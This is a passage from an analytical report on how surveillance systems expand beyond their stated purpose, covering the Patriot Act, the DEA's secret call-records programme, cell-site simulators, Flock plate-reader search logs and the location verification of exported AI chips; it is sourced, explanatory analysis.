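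That is the kind of opportunity Higgs describes, but the figures can't show whether there was a ratchet, because nobody published a yearly count before 2001 and the later growth can't be compared with an earlier trend. A careful reader of Section 213 could have predicted in 2001 that drug cases would dominate, so when forecasting how a system will spread, it helps to record the law's text as well as the speeches about it.

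### Wording that leaves room for the next threat

When a rule names a threat and adds "or other serious crime", the addition can bring in less serious offences. The Eurodac regulations allow police searches for "terrorist offences or other serious criminal offences". The second group covers offences on the European arrest warrant list that carry a possible sentence of at least three years. That list has 32 categories, including swindling and product piracy. An investigator should therefore look up how such a phrase is defined and write out the least serious offence that qualifies.

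When a monitoring law covers offences according to the length of the prison sentence, its scope can change without anyone amending it. If parliament raises the maximum penalty for shoplifting from one year to two, a DNA register that covers offences carrying 18 months or more will include shoplifters. Lists that an official may extend by order are even easier to widen, because no vote is needed. Words such as "including" and "in particular" usually mean that a list gives only examples.

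Before a monitoring power is extended, people often complain of a "gap" or "loophole" in it. They treat the existing power as normal and its limit as a fault, as the European Commission did when it proposed police access to Eurodac. Controls that cover shipping AI chips but not renting them invite the same complaint. The complaint may be right, but it needs evidence that the missing power would have made a difference, which the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for in 2012.

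### Sunset clauses and fresh votes

In a parliament with two chambers, either chamber can keep a permanent power in force by refusing to repeal it, but a sunset clause lets either chamber end the power by refusing to renew it. The clause therefore matters most when the chambers disagree, and changes little when both fear being blamed for the next attack.

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, and set it to expire after six months. Parliament repeatedly renewed or replaced the law until a permanent one took over in 2001. The 1984 version extended the arrest powers to cover international terrorism as well as terrorism connected with Northern Ireland.

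The American record is more mixed. Congress put expiry dates on 16 sections of the Patriot Act and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Section 215, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, kept its expiry date. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the section came up for renewal, and let its wider powers lapse in 2020. Section 213, on delayed-notice warrants, never had an expiry date.

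Renewal debates also draw attention to how agencies use a power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and the FBI can search the results for information about Americans. According to The Record, the 2024 renewal debate followed revelations that the FBI had searched for people connected with the 2020 George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol. The FBI's searches for information about Americans fell from 2,964,643 in 2021 to 57,094 in 2023, but have since risen. The approaching vote gave the FBI a reason to search less, though the counts alone can't prove it caused the fall.

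Under a sunset clause, legislators normally vote on whether to renew the whole power, so a lawmaker who supports using it against terrorism but not against drugs has to accept both uses or neither. Requiring a separate vote for each new purpose avoids this. Eurodac comes close to such a rule, because each of its main expansions needed a new regulation. The votes didn't stop either expansion, but nearly six years passed between the first formal proposal for police access and the first searches, and the police had to accept strict conditions. By contrast, a single vote in 2001 applied Section 213 to every federal crime.

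An expiry date for the system works best together with a closed list of purposes that only the legislature can extend. Legislators also need a count of uses for each purpose before they vote. If Congress had required this count from the start, its members would have known when they renewed the Patriot Act how few delayed-notice searches concerned terrorism.

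## Weak public visibility

Officials who extend a monitoring system expect to face a political penalty, *p*, only if other people notice the change. EU legislators had to defend each expansion of Eurodac in public because they voted on it. An official who approves a similar change by internal memo may never have to defend it.

### How an unseen use becomes cheap

For a new use to hurt the officials who approve it, outsiders have to learn of it, think it worth reporting, and organise against it. Let *d*, *r* and *a* be the chances of these three things, each assuming that the one before has happened, and let *L* be the damage to the officials if all three do. Then

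*p* = *d* × *r* × *a* × *L*

Suppose *L* is 40 and the chances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so *p* is 4. If the marginal cost is 1, a new use has to be worth more than 5. If secrecy cuts *d* from 0.5 to 0.05, *p* falls to 0.4, and a use worth 1.5 is enough. People may be angrier about a use that officials hid from them, but even if that tripled *L*, *p* would be only 1.2. Delay lowers *p* further, because officials who expect to retire before the use becomes public have little reason to worry about the reaction.

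Expanding a system in small steps lowers *r*. A newspaper will report that the police have built a national database, but probably not that a ninth agency has received a login or that the retention period has risen from 18 to 24 months. Such changes can go unread even when they appear in a public annex.

Spreading costs over many people lowers *a*. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a secondary use saves one police agency $3 million a year and costs each of 10 million people $2 worth of privacy. The public loses far more than the agency gains, but nobody will give up a Saturday to save $2, and anyone who objects can hope that somebody else will do the work. The agency, meanwhile, can assign staff to defend the programme. Olson's theory explains civil-liberties groups less well, since they organise on behalf of large and scattered publics.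 Their members seem to care about the principle as well as their own $2, but even these groups have to know about a secondary use before they can oppose it.

### Patrols and fire alarms

Legislators can supervise an agency in two ways, which McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called police patrols and fire alarms. On a patrol, they inspect some of the agency's work whether or not anyone has complained. With a fire alarm, they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and investigate when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because the people affected do most of the watching at their own expense. So Congress isn't necessarily neglecting its job when it makes few inspections.

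This works only if people know what an agency has done to them. A caller doesn't notice an agent looking up a phone record the way a farmer notices a subsidy stopping. Opinio Juris' *Eyes on Spies* (2011) discusses the political scientist Amy Zegart's work on intelligence oversight. Zegart told Good Authority that think tanks and interest groups help Congress oversee other fields, but that secrecy leaves it to oversee intelligence on its own. Members of Congress also have little to gain from patrolling, since, as former CIA director Michael Hayden once told Zegart, nobody gets a bridge built by sitting on an intelligence committee.

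People who suspect that an agency is watching them may be unable to take the matter to court. The digital-rights group EFF notes that the US government has argued for years that people cannot challenge surveillance under Section 702, a foreign-intelligence power, because they cannot prove it was used on them.

Routine inspections don't depend on complaints and can take little work. If 5 per cent of searches fall outside the declared purpose, an inspector who checks 100 at random has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>).

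### Layering and conversion

Inspectors should look for different things depending on how the system is changing. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* describes several ways institutions change. The two that matter most for monitoring systems are layering, where people add new rules to the old ones, and conversion, where people put unchanged rules to a new use.

| | Layering | Conversion |
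|---|---|---|
| Trace it leaves | A dated amendment, order or contract | Many separate decisions and searches |
| How an outsider can find it | By comparing versions of the text | By examining how people use the system |
| Example | The Eurodac regulations of 2013 and 2024 | Danish police storing DNA traces from burglaries |

Conversion is harder to see because the wording of the rules stays the same. Mahoney and Thelen expect it where a rule leaves a lot of room for interpretation and opponents have little power to block a new reading. Secrecy removes even that little power, so a secret system with a loosely worded legal basis should change mainly by conversion.

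Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, call conversion one of the "hidden faces" of institutional change. They give the example of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade". Companies persuaded federal courts that union organising was also a restraint of trade. The unions almost certainly noticed this new use of the law, since companies were using it against them in court. Conversion is fully hidden only when the people affected can't see the new use either.

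### The DEA's records of foreign calls

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ran a system of this kind from 1993 to 2013. Federal law lets the DEA issue its own subpoenas, without asking a judge, for records that are "relevant or material" to a drug investigation. Agents normally use this power to get records about a particular suspect, but the DEA also used it to collect records of all calls from the United States to chosen countries over several phone companies' networks, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019). The records gave the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The DEA deleted them after two years.

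The DEA tracked international phone calls involving as many as 116 countries, according to USA Today's *U.S. secretly tracked billions of calls for decades* (2015), which called the programme the government's first known effort to gather data on Americans in bulk. ABA Journal's *DEA tracked billions of international phone calls in 'blueprint' for NSA program* adds that the DEA processed the records on Pentagon supercomputers. A country qualified if the DEA found that it had a "nexus to drugs". Managers reviewed the list regularly, and by 2012 they had widened the test to include countries where drug money was supporting terrorism. They layered new uses onto the programme in steps that were too small to be reported, even if the list had been public.

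The more important change was in what the records were used for. An agent who wanted a search had to explain how a phone number was connected to an active case. A DEA manager told the inspector general that before 2006 the reviewers took a "very hard line" and refused any request with no link to drugs. After that, they sometimes approved other federal agencies' requests about other kinds of crime. The DEA could find no document that considered whether this was allowed. Its subpoenas had assured the phone companies that only drug-enforcement authorities would use the records, and only for their own investigations.

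Homeland Security Investigations, part of ICE, used the records to investigate a suspected breach of the US trade embargo against Iran. The government defended the search by citing an established rule that one police agency may pass lawfully obtained evidence to another, even for a different purpose. On that reading, the words "relevant or material" limit what the DEA may collect but not how anyone may use it later. The FBI also used the records, mainly to trace the networks of large drug organisations. The FBI and the DEA said requests outside drug cases were uncommon. The inspector general could not check this, because the DEA would have had to go through all the requests by hand to count them.

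### Why no alarm went off

Several groups could have raised an alarm about the programme. The phone companies knew about the subpoenas, and if one had refused to comply, the matter might have come before a judge. But when companies did refuse, the DEA chose not to take them to court, in order to keep the programme secret.

Defendants might have challenged the searches, but agents had instructions to keep the results out of court papers and obtain the same evidence again by another route. The DEA calls this practice parallel construction. NACDL's *Nation's Criminal Defense Bar* (2015), a statement from an association of defence lawyers, quotes USA Today's finding that the DEA kept the data out of prosecutions to keep the programme secret. The inspector general saw nothing inherently wrong with parallel construction and compared it to confirming a confidential tip. But according to some DEA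 training material, agents could not share the results even with prosecutors, who have a duty to look for evidence that the defence is entitled to see.

Patrols did no better. Four members of Congress received briefings in 1996 and 1997, and no others did until 2007. That year the DEA assured a congressional committee that it kept a detailed audit trail of every request. But it never carried out an audit "because no allegations of problems had been made", a manager explained. The DEA was waiting for a fire alarm, but the people whose calls it had recorded could not raise one because they did not know that the programme existed.

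Some government lawyers had doubts. In 1999 the FBI's general counsel judged the subpoenas "legally defensible" but "founded on uncertain legal ground". The DEA's acting head then ordered a memorandum to "act as a counter" to these concerns. It concluded that the collection was lawful but did not address important court decisions that suggested otherwise. Only a few people saw it.

The collection stopped because of a leak about another agency. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Justice Department had the DEA suspend its own collection on 5 August. The DEA asked to restart it in September, received more than 30 legal questions and withdrew the request in August 2014. Under the system that replaced it, phone companies keep the records and the DEA asks for calls to or from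 particular numbers. The public learned of the old programme in January 2015, when the government disclosed it in the Iran embargo case. The court let prosecutors use their evidence because its link to the phone search was too remote to justify excluding it, and did not decide whether the collection had been legal.

The Justice Department inspector general's review took until 2019, partly because the DEA withheld or delayed documents early on. The review found that the DEA had not done a full legal analysis before it started bulk collection, and that it had supported non-drug investigations "on an unknown number of occasions". It made 16 recommendations, including a written legal assessment before any new bulk collection. In March 2025 the inspector general's office released a less redacted version, with much more about Hemisphere, a separate programme in which a phone company searches its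 own billions of call records for investigators.

### Cell-site simulators

Secrecy can also be a condition of buying equipment. A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast, so nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and approximate location. For years the FBI required local police to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could buy one. The agreement signed by the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, allowed the FBI to ask for a case to be dropped if pursuing it might reveal details of the device. That agreement became public in 2015 after a lawsuit.

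In the same year a Baltimore detective testified that the city's police had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007, which suggests that the device had become a routine tool. Judges had often approved the tracking without knowing what equipment the police were using, because the applications described it in terms that fitted older, more limited methods. Defence lawyers eventually exposed the practice by asking how the police had found their clients, which they could do because many of the searches ended in an arrest. In 2016 a Maryland appeals court upheld a decision to exclude evidence from one such search.

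### Expansions that nobody hid

Legislatures often widen monitoring systems openly, so function creep does not require low visibility. *We Built a Surveillance State. What Now?*, by POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, notes that the Patriot Act and its renewals had strong support from both US parties. It also describes a published rule change on taking DNA from detained migrants, including children as young as 14, which helped the FBI's collection grow to samples from about 21 million people. In *Tracing the Origins of a 'New American Surveillance State'*, a review of a book by the journalist Byron Tau, Lamdan (2025) remarks that secret programmes people rejected as too invasive in the early 2000s look "quaint" beside those that agencies now run openly.

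These cases still fit the formula for *p*. When an expansion is public, *d* is close to 1, but *p* stays low if few people object or if those who object cannot punish anyone. Detained migrants know that an officer has taken their DNA, and each may lose a lot as a result, so Olson's problem of small and scattered losses does not apply, but they have no vote. Publicity is therefore a strong safeguard when a system covers most voters but a weak one when it monitors unpopular or powerless people.

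A public vote can also extend a use that the public doesn't know about. Congress extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2010 and 2011. The text allowed the FBI to obtain business records, but the NSA was using it to collect phone records in bulk. Only a very small number of people in Congress and the Justice Department were allowed to see the inspector general's classified findings. Most voters could read the law but could not have known how it was being used. An expiry date helped to end the bulk collection after Snowden revealed it. But an expiry date is much less useful against conversion if legislators see only the text.

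### Does secrecy start an expansion or prolong it?

The DEA's history better supports the view that secrecy prolongs expansions. The call records were secret from the start, but for about thirteen years the reviewers refused requests outside drug cases. In 1999 the DEA and the FBI discussed sharing the whole collection for a non-drug programme, but the inspector general found no evidence that they did so. Exposure, however, had a quick effect, since the DEA stopped collecting the records within two months of Snowden's first disclosures.

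Secrecy even prevented one expansion. In 2005 the DEA wanted to use similar untargeted subpoenas for another project. Justice Department lawyers warned that if the subpoenas became public, a court or Congress might restrict the DEA's subpoena power and endanger its existing programmes. They persuaded the DEA to get the information another way. Officials who value a secret programme may avoid new uses that make its discovery more likely.

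The best evidence on the other side is a smaller DEA programme. From 2008 the DEA used subpoenas to collect the names of everyone who bought a certain product from selected sellers, and checked them against police databases. The product is blacked out in the official version, but Gizmodo reported that a missed redaction pointed to money counters. It also quoted a 2008 email in which a DEA official thought the project could go on "unless a federal court tells us we can't do this". No court was likely to do so, because the programme was secret, and this expected lack of scrutiny seems to have helped it get going. The DEA stopped issuing these subpoenas in September 2013, after the inspector general started asking about them, so here a patrol succeeded without any complaint from the buyers.

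Secrecy can do a lot of harm even if it only makes expansions last longer. Suppose officials add one secondary use every two years, whether or not anyone is watching. If the public can see the uses and each lasts four years before somebody stops it, about two will be running at any time. If the uses are secret and each lasts twenty years, about ten will eventually be running, even though secrecy didn't cause any of them to be added.

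Known cases are also a biased sample. People have little reason to leak secret programmes that never went beyond their purpose, and some programmes that did may still be secret. A fair test would compare similar agencies that have the same kind of data under different disclosure rules, such as police forces in neighbouring states, and count the new uses of the data that each agency adds per year.

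### Signs of low visibility

An investigator can start by checking whether the rules on permitted uses are in a classified annex or an unpublished memorandum. A vendor's trade-secret claim deserves attention if it covers what the system does as well as how it works. Spending can be hard to find too, and POGO warns that local police budgets rarely have a separate line for buying data. Lamdan also points to non-disclosure agreements and officials' refusals to confirm or deny that records exist.

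None of these signs proves that a system has spread, because secrecy can serve the declared purpose. For example, smugglers who know which containers a port scans will use the others. That justifies hiding how containers are selected, but seldom justifies hiding the list of purposes, the agencies with access or last year's number of searches. The most telling sign is that an agency publishes no count of searches by purpose, because that count is the figure most likely to reveal a conversion.

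### What published logs can reveal

When governments or companies have published counts of how monitoring powers are used, the figures have often changed the debate. US figures showed that delayed-notice searches, authorised by a law passed after a terrorist attack, were used mostly in drug cases, and Google's showed how quickly police had adopted geofence warrants. Counts can also calm fears, as Eurodac's did by showing how rarely police searched the database. But totals can hide individual abuses, and only logs of each search revealed how some police forces were using licence-plate readers.

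A useful log gives the date of each search, the agency that ran it, the agency that asked for it, the type of offence and whether the search produced anything. Publishing it a few months late, without names or case numbers, protects most investigations. The log should also record bulk transfers, because an agency with its own copy of the data can search it without leaving a further trace.

The field for the reason behind a request is the weakest part. In the system that replaced the DEA's bulk collection, agents chose from a fixed list of general ways they might have come across a phone number, such as from an informant. They could add remarks, but the DEA typically accepted a single sentence that gave a conclusion and few facts. Its audits covered thousands of requests and mainly confirmed that agents had selected an item from the list for each one. The inspector general recommended tracing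 a sample of requests back to the case files, which would show whether the stated reasons were true.

In June 2017 the DEA added a function that counts requests for drug cases separately from requests for other cases. Such a count can make a new use politically harder only if someone outside the agency sees it.

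## Weighing the drivers together: police licence-plate readers

Police use of Flock Safety's cameras is easier to count from records than the DEA's case, because the company's software logs a reason for every search. A licence-plate reader photographs passing vehicles and turns their plates into text that police can search. Flock, an Atlanta company founded around 2017, says it has more than 120,000 such cameras in 49 states, according to Watford (2026). An investigator can use its logs to apply the whole procedure to the network, from baseline to prediction.

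### The baseline

| Fact | Flock's network in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| What it collects | Plate, make, model, colour and other visible features, with the time and place |
| About whom | Every driver who passes a camera |
| Who holds it | Flock, for the police force or town that runs the cameras; 30 days by default |
| Who may use it | That force, and any others it chooses to share with, up to a national pool |
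| For what | Solving crimes and finding missing people |

Most of these facts come from Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), which says that Flock built its national search, National Lookup, for far-reaching crimes such as human trafficking and for missing persons. Flock published it that June to answer its critics, so it is a late and self-interested source for a baseline. Each town's contract and council vote would be better evidence, but there are thousands of them.

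Even ownership of the data is disputed. Flock says its customers own the records, but in July 2026 the Los Angeles police declined to renew their contract over terms that they said gave ownership to Flock (Smalley 2026, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*).

The limits on use were loose. Officers had to give a reason for each search but did not need a warrant, and each police force wrote its own policy. Some states set their own limits. From 2024, for example, Illinois barred out-of-state police from searching its cameras in immigration or abortion cases.

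Flock permanently stores each search in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. One town's log can therefore show what police all over the country have been looking for.

### What the logs revealed

Researchers used a public-records request to obtain a log of licence-plate camera searches from the police in Danville, Illinois. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported in 2025 that the log contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock, the camera company, so it asked local officers to run searches on its behalf. Officers mentioned ICE in searches under both the Biden and Trump administrations, but every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Trump's inauguration. Illinois had already banned immigration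 searches of its cameras, and Flock had made outside agencies promise to comply.

Flock replied that working with federal agencies was "a local decision". Two months later its chief executive admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that Flock had itself run pilots with two federal agencies, to combat human trafficking and fentanyl, and that some of its public statements had been inaccurate. Flock paused the pilots. The Daily Herald reported that University of Washington researchers had found three ways Border Patrol reached local databases in Washington state: some police forces authorised its access, others had their databases accessed without expressly permitting it, and some officers searched on its behalf.

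On 9 May 2025 a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, ran two licence-plate searches and gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The first covered one week of data from 17,684 cameras, and the second covered a month of data from 83,345 cameras. The sheriff told 404 Media that the woman's family feared for her safety, and Flock called it a search for a missing person. Records that EFF later obtained show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" over the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, and the prosecutors said no. Almost a month after the search, the sergeant wrote that he had feared her partner had hurt her.

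The records contradict the claim that nobody was investigating her, but they can't prove the sergeant's motive. His motive matters for the classification because the declared purposes of the national search included finding missing people but not investigating abortions.

EFF also collected logs of more than 12 million searches run by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025, and checked the reason field for protest-related words. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38. Police in Lubbock, Texas, searched for one Tennessee plate across 5,966 networks (a network is one agency's set of cameras).

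The method can overcount protest searches, because some of those it counts concerned crimes, including threats against the protesters. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, for instance, ran 22 searches after a tip about someone planning harm. It can also undercount them, because about 20 per cent of all searches gave a vague reason such as "investigation", and nobody can tell what those were for. Even 1,000 protest searches would be only one in 12,000 of all searches, while the vague ones would number about 2.4 million. EFF wants towns to shut the cameras down and picked its examples with that in mind. But the officers wrote the reasons themselves, so the logs are good evidence that these uses occurred, though poor evidence of how common they were.

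In May 2026 EFF described more ordinary uses. Police at Buford City Schools in Georgia, which has about 6,000 pupils, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether families lived in the district, over half of all their searches. Officers at 26 agencies had searched because of noise complaints, and several agencies seemed to be checking job applicants.

Buford defended its checks as a way to stop families from enrolling under false addresses. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, said they had searched only when they suspected a false statement, and promised to document such searches better. A North Carolina police chief blamed an investigator's "poor choice of words" for an entry about an employment check.

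The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that The Washington Post found at least 50 officers who had been accused, charged or convicted of using plate readers to spy on people, often girlfriends and ex-wives. Such spying is misuse rather than function creep, because no police force has made it part of its work. But searches that take little effort make both easier, and the scandal did much to turn the public against the cameras.

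### Vigilant's offer to Texas police

In 2016 another company, Vigilant Solutions, offered Texas police free plate readers on condition that they also use them to find drivers who owed court fines. ABA Journal's *Texas police turn into 'mobile debt collectors' with license-reader program* explains that a new state law let officers take payment on the spot. Vigilant would add 25 per cent to each payment and keep the extra, so a driver who owed $400 would pay $500. The contract also created utilisation pressure, because Vigilant could cancel it if the police did not make their "best efforts" to clear more warrants. Vigilant would also keep the records of every passing driver indefinitely.

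The council in Kyle, Texas, approved the offer in January 2016. EFF then published a report on the scheme, and the press and public objected. At a second hearing in February, councillors questioned Vigilant about how it stored and shared the data, and learned that the police had written no policy for controlling the data. They rescinded the deal by six votes to one before the police had installed any readers, according to EFF. Vigilant had offered to delete the data if the city ever left the scheme, but the council did not vote on that proposal.

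The Kyle contract openly included debt collection, so the system did not outgrow its stated purpose. The case is still useful because the council considered nearly the same offer twice within weeks, and the main difference was how much attention the offer received.

### Cancellations, laws and product changes

The campaign group DeFlock counted more than 50 agencies or places that cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026, according to Associated Press' *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026). TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that another group, Secure Justice, counted 90 terminations in August alone and 214 since 2021. Those 214 terminations amount to only about 4 per cent of the more than 5,000 communities that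 404 Media said had Flock cameras in 2025.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* dates each entry by the vote, announcement or news report, and the cameras may stay up after that date. Feder (2026) writes in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that a month after the city of Plymouth cancelled its contract, Flock still would not say when it would remove the hardware, and the police chief unplugged it.

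The cancellations continued into the winter. In September the council in Albany, California, let its Flock contract lapse and turned down a replacement with fewer cameras (Aleksey, *Flock is out*, 2026). Columbus, Ohio, will stop using plate readers when its contract ends on 25 December (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026). Two Republican-led states, Florida and Texas, also acted in late August. Florida barred the readers from state highways. The governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, just before a newspaper revealed that one agency had quietly spent $30 million from a car-insurance tax on them.

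Legislatures had moved more slowly. In 2025 lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills on plate readers, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia passed them, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025). Washington followed with a law in March 2026. According to the advocacy groups American Immigration Council and IRIS, it lets police use plate readers only for listed kinds of case, bans immigration searches and requires the data to be deleted after 21 days. MRSC's *Closing the Blinds* notes that the law also exempts plate-reader data from public-records requests. This protects drivers, but if agencies also apply the exemption to their search logs, outsiders will find it harder to detect new uses of the data.

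Connecticut's law, in force since 1 October, avoids this problem by keeping the logs public once agencies have removed the plate data. It too sets a 21-day limit and bans immigration searches. But it openly permits other secondary uses, including collecting parking fines and checking that owners have paid property tax on their cars (Chen, 2026, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*).

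Flock has changed its product several times. In June 2025 it began to block searches of Illinois cameras when the officer's stated reason was forbidden there, but officers could bypass the block by typing "investigation" or "hehehe", according to ACLU (2026). Flock then replaced the text box for reasons with a menu of offences. In August 2026, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that Flock would cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, although existing customers would keep their current periods. Cities will be able to choose which offences other agencies may search their cameras for. By the end of the year, every police user must enter a case code and every force must adopt a tool that flags unusual searches.

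The ACLU called the shorter period a possible step forward, but objected that no independent party had tested the flagging tool. The tool has nonetheless led to the firing of four officers and two civilian employees in Savannah, Georgia. The case codes will help only if somebody compares them with the case files. Otherwise they may work no better than the address field on ICE's request to the tax service.

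### Which drivers the changes needed

A driver was necessary if the change would not have happened without it. If the change would have happened anyway, but later or on a smaller scale, the driver only sped it up or made it larger.

Nearly all the uses in the logs required stored data that was easy to search. The Johnson County sergeant could add more than 65,000 cameras to a search by running one more query. Some of Buford's searches covered 5,800 networks, and a school officer is unlikely to have phoned that many police forces to ask about one family's car.

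Sunk investment was also necessary, in the sense that towns had already paid for the cameras. But because this was true in every case, it can't explain why one use spread and another didn't.

Agencies' interests explain much of that difference. The cameras and the effort of running a query did not change when Trump was inaugurated, but the federal government's demand for immigration searches soon did. Buford's police had the same tools as thousands of other agencies, and EFF could name only a few others that checked where pupils lived, though the vague entries may hide more.

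Adjacent threats sped up federal access, since Flock cited trafficking and fentanyl to justify its pilots. These threats had little to do with the residency checks.

Weak visibility mattered most in Kyle, where publicity ended the deal. It probably prolonged the immigration searches, because towns seldom read the logs they had. But the checks in Buford didn't depend on it, since the district defended them after they became public.

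### Three ways of combining the answers

Each driver scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is present and 2 if it is strong. The scores below are rough judgements, listed in the order investment, data, agencies, threat and visibility. Under the first method, which adds the scores, a use is predicted to go ahead if the total is at least 6 out of 10. Under the second, which multiplies them, it is predicted to go ahead if every driver scores at least 1. The third method is to look for a single condition whose absence would have stopped the change.

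| Proposed use | Scores | Sum | Product | Condition that would have stopped it if missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration searches, 2025 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 9: yes | 16: yes | Cheap access to other forces' data | Went ahead |
| Residency checks in Buford | 2, 2, 2, 0, 1 | 7: yes | 0: no | Cheap access, or the district's interest | Went ahead |
| Fine collection in Kyle, January 2016 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 8: yes | 8: yes | Weak visibility | Approved |
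| The same, February 2016 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 6: yes | 0: no | Weak visibility, now gone | Rescinded |

Adding the scores gives the wrong prediction for the second Kyle vote, because the other four drivers outweigh the missing one. Raising the threshold to 7 would fix this, but only someone who already knew the outcome would think to raise it. The inequality *b* > *c* + *p* also adds its terms, but they are all in the same unit, whereas a 2 for cheap data may not count for as much as a 2 for weak visibility.

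Multiplying the scores gets Buford wrong because it treats every driver as necessary, and the residency checks there did not need an adjacent threat. The product is also very sensitive to small judgements. If the investigator lowered the threat score for immigration from 1 to 0, the sum would fall only from 9 to 8, but the product would fall from 16 to 0. Multiplication suits a process in which every step must happen, such as outsiders learning of a use, reporting it and organising against it.

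Looking for the missing condition is the most useful method for someone drafting a contract or law, because it gives them something to change. Its answers depend on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and few cases show that as clearly as the two votes in Kyle. The method can also fail when users have alternatives. Border Patrol had three ways into Washington's databases, so none of them was necessary when tested alone, although closing all three would have kept the agency out. An investigator should therefore also test groups of conditions that can substitute for one another.

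### A prediction, and the limits of one case

The next expansion may come from Flock's new Evidence Mode, which lets detectives keep records related to an active case for more than seven days. Agencies will then accumulate older records, including some about people who merely drove past the same camera. We predict that by the end of 2027, police will have used records preserved for one investigation in unrelated ones, without a new council vote. The cause would again be that stored data is easy to reuse. Requiring police to delete the records once the original case closes would remove that cause. Connecticut law already requires this for cases that end without charges.

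We cannot tell from one system which driver matters most in general. Every search in the logs used a network that was already paid for and cost almost nothing to run, so we cannot measure how much less police would have searched if the cameras had not yet been bought or if queries had been expensive. We can compare the effect of visibility in Kyle, but only from one vote by one council.

Flock's network is also famous because it spread, so it belongs to the same biased sample as the secret programmes that leaked. A fairer study would cover all 3,900 agencies in EFF's logs, including those whose logs show nothing unusual, and measure how the share of searches outside the declared purpose varies with retention periods and case-code rules. It would first need a way to classify vague entries, because otherwise an agency with careless officers could look better than one whose officers recorded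 their reasons precisely.

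## AI chip monitoring: what is collected and how its use has widened

Anyone who wants to monitor an AI chip's work has to combine sales records, measurements from the machine and what the owner is willing to report, because a camera can't capture that work the way a plate reader captures a passing car.

AI chips carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most of the chips in dispute are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States has been tightening its export controls on advanced computing since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says they aim to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that the most advanced models need, because such models have military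 as well as civilian uses. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers.

### Four facts about a chip

| Fact | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | Reply times, site visits | The margin of error may cross a border |
| Who owns it | Sales records, company registers | A front company can buy for somebody else |
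| Who rents it | The data centre's customer records | A customer can pass its access on |
| What it computes | Power and utilisation data, the customer's word | Different jobs can look alike |

Controlling shipments requires only the first two facts. But a company in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without the chip moving or changing owner. The growth of neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, has made the other two facts matter to the US government.

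### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, and the chip needs at least *h* milliseconds to prepare it, the chip's distance in kilometres is at most

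200 × (*t* − *h*) / 2

The time is divided by two because the signal travels out and back. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 6 milliseconds, and the chip spent 1 of those preparing it. The chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds plus preparation time. Even if the operator had a radio link that carried signals at the full speed of light in air, the limit would rise only to 750 kilometres.

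A smuggler can make a chip look farther from the server by delaying its reply, but would struggle to make it look closer, because the chip can't reply before the question arrives. A slow reply proves little. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur on a bad connection. An honest operator can show that the chip is where they declared it by having it reply quickly to a server nearer that site.

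Cables bend and routers add delay, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. At best, the method can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres), which requires accounting for all but a third of a millisecond of the delay. That precision is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses communication delays and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be. A fast reply shows only that some machine near the timing server answered. That machine could be an ordinary computer replying in place of a chip that has been moved, so the check also needs proof of the chip's identity.

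### Proving which chip answered

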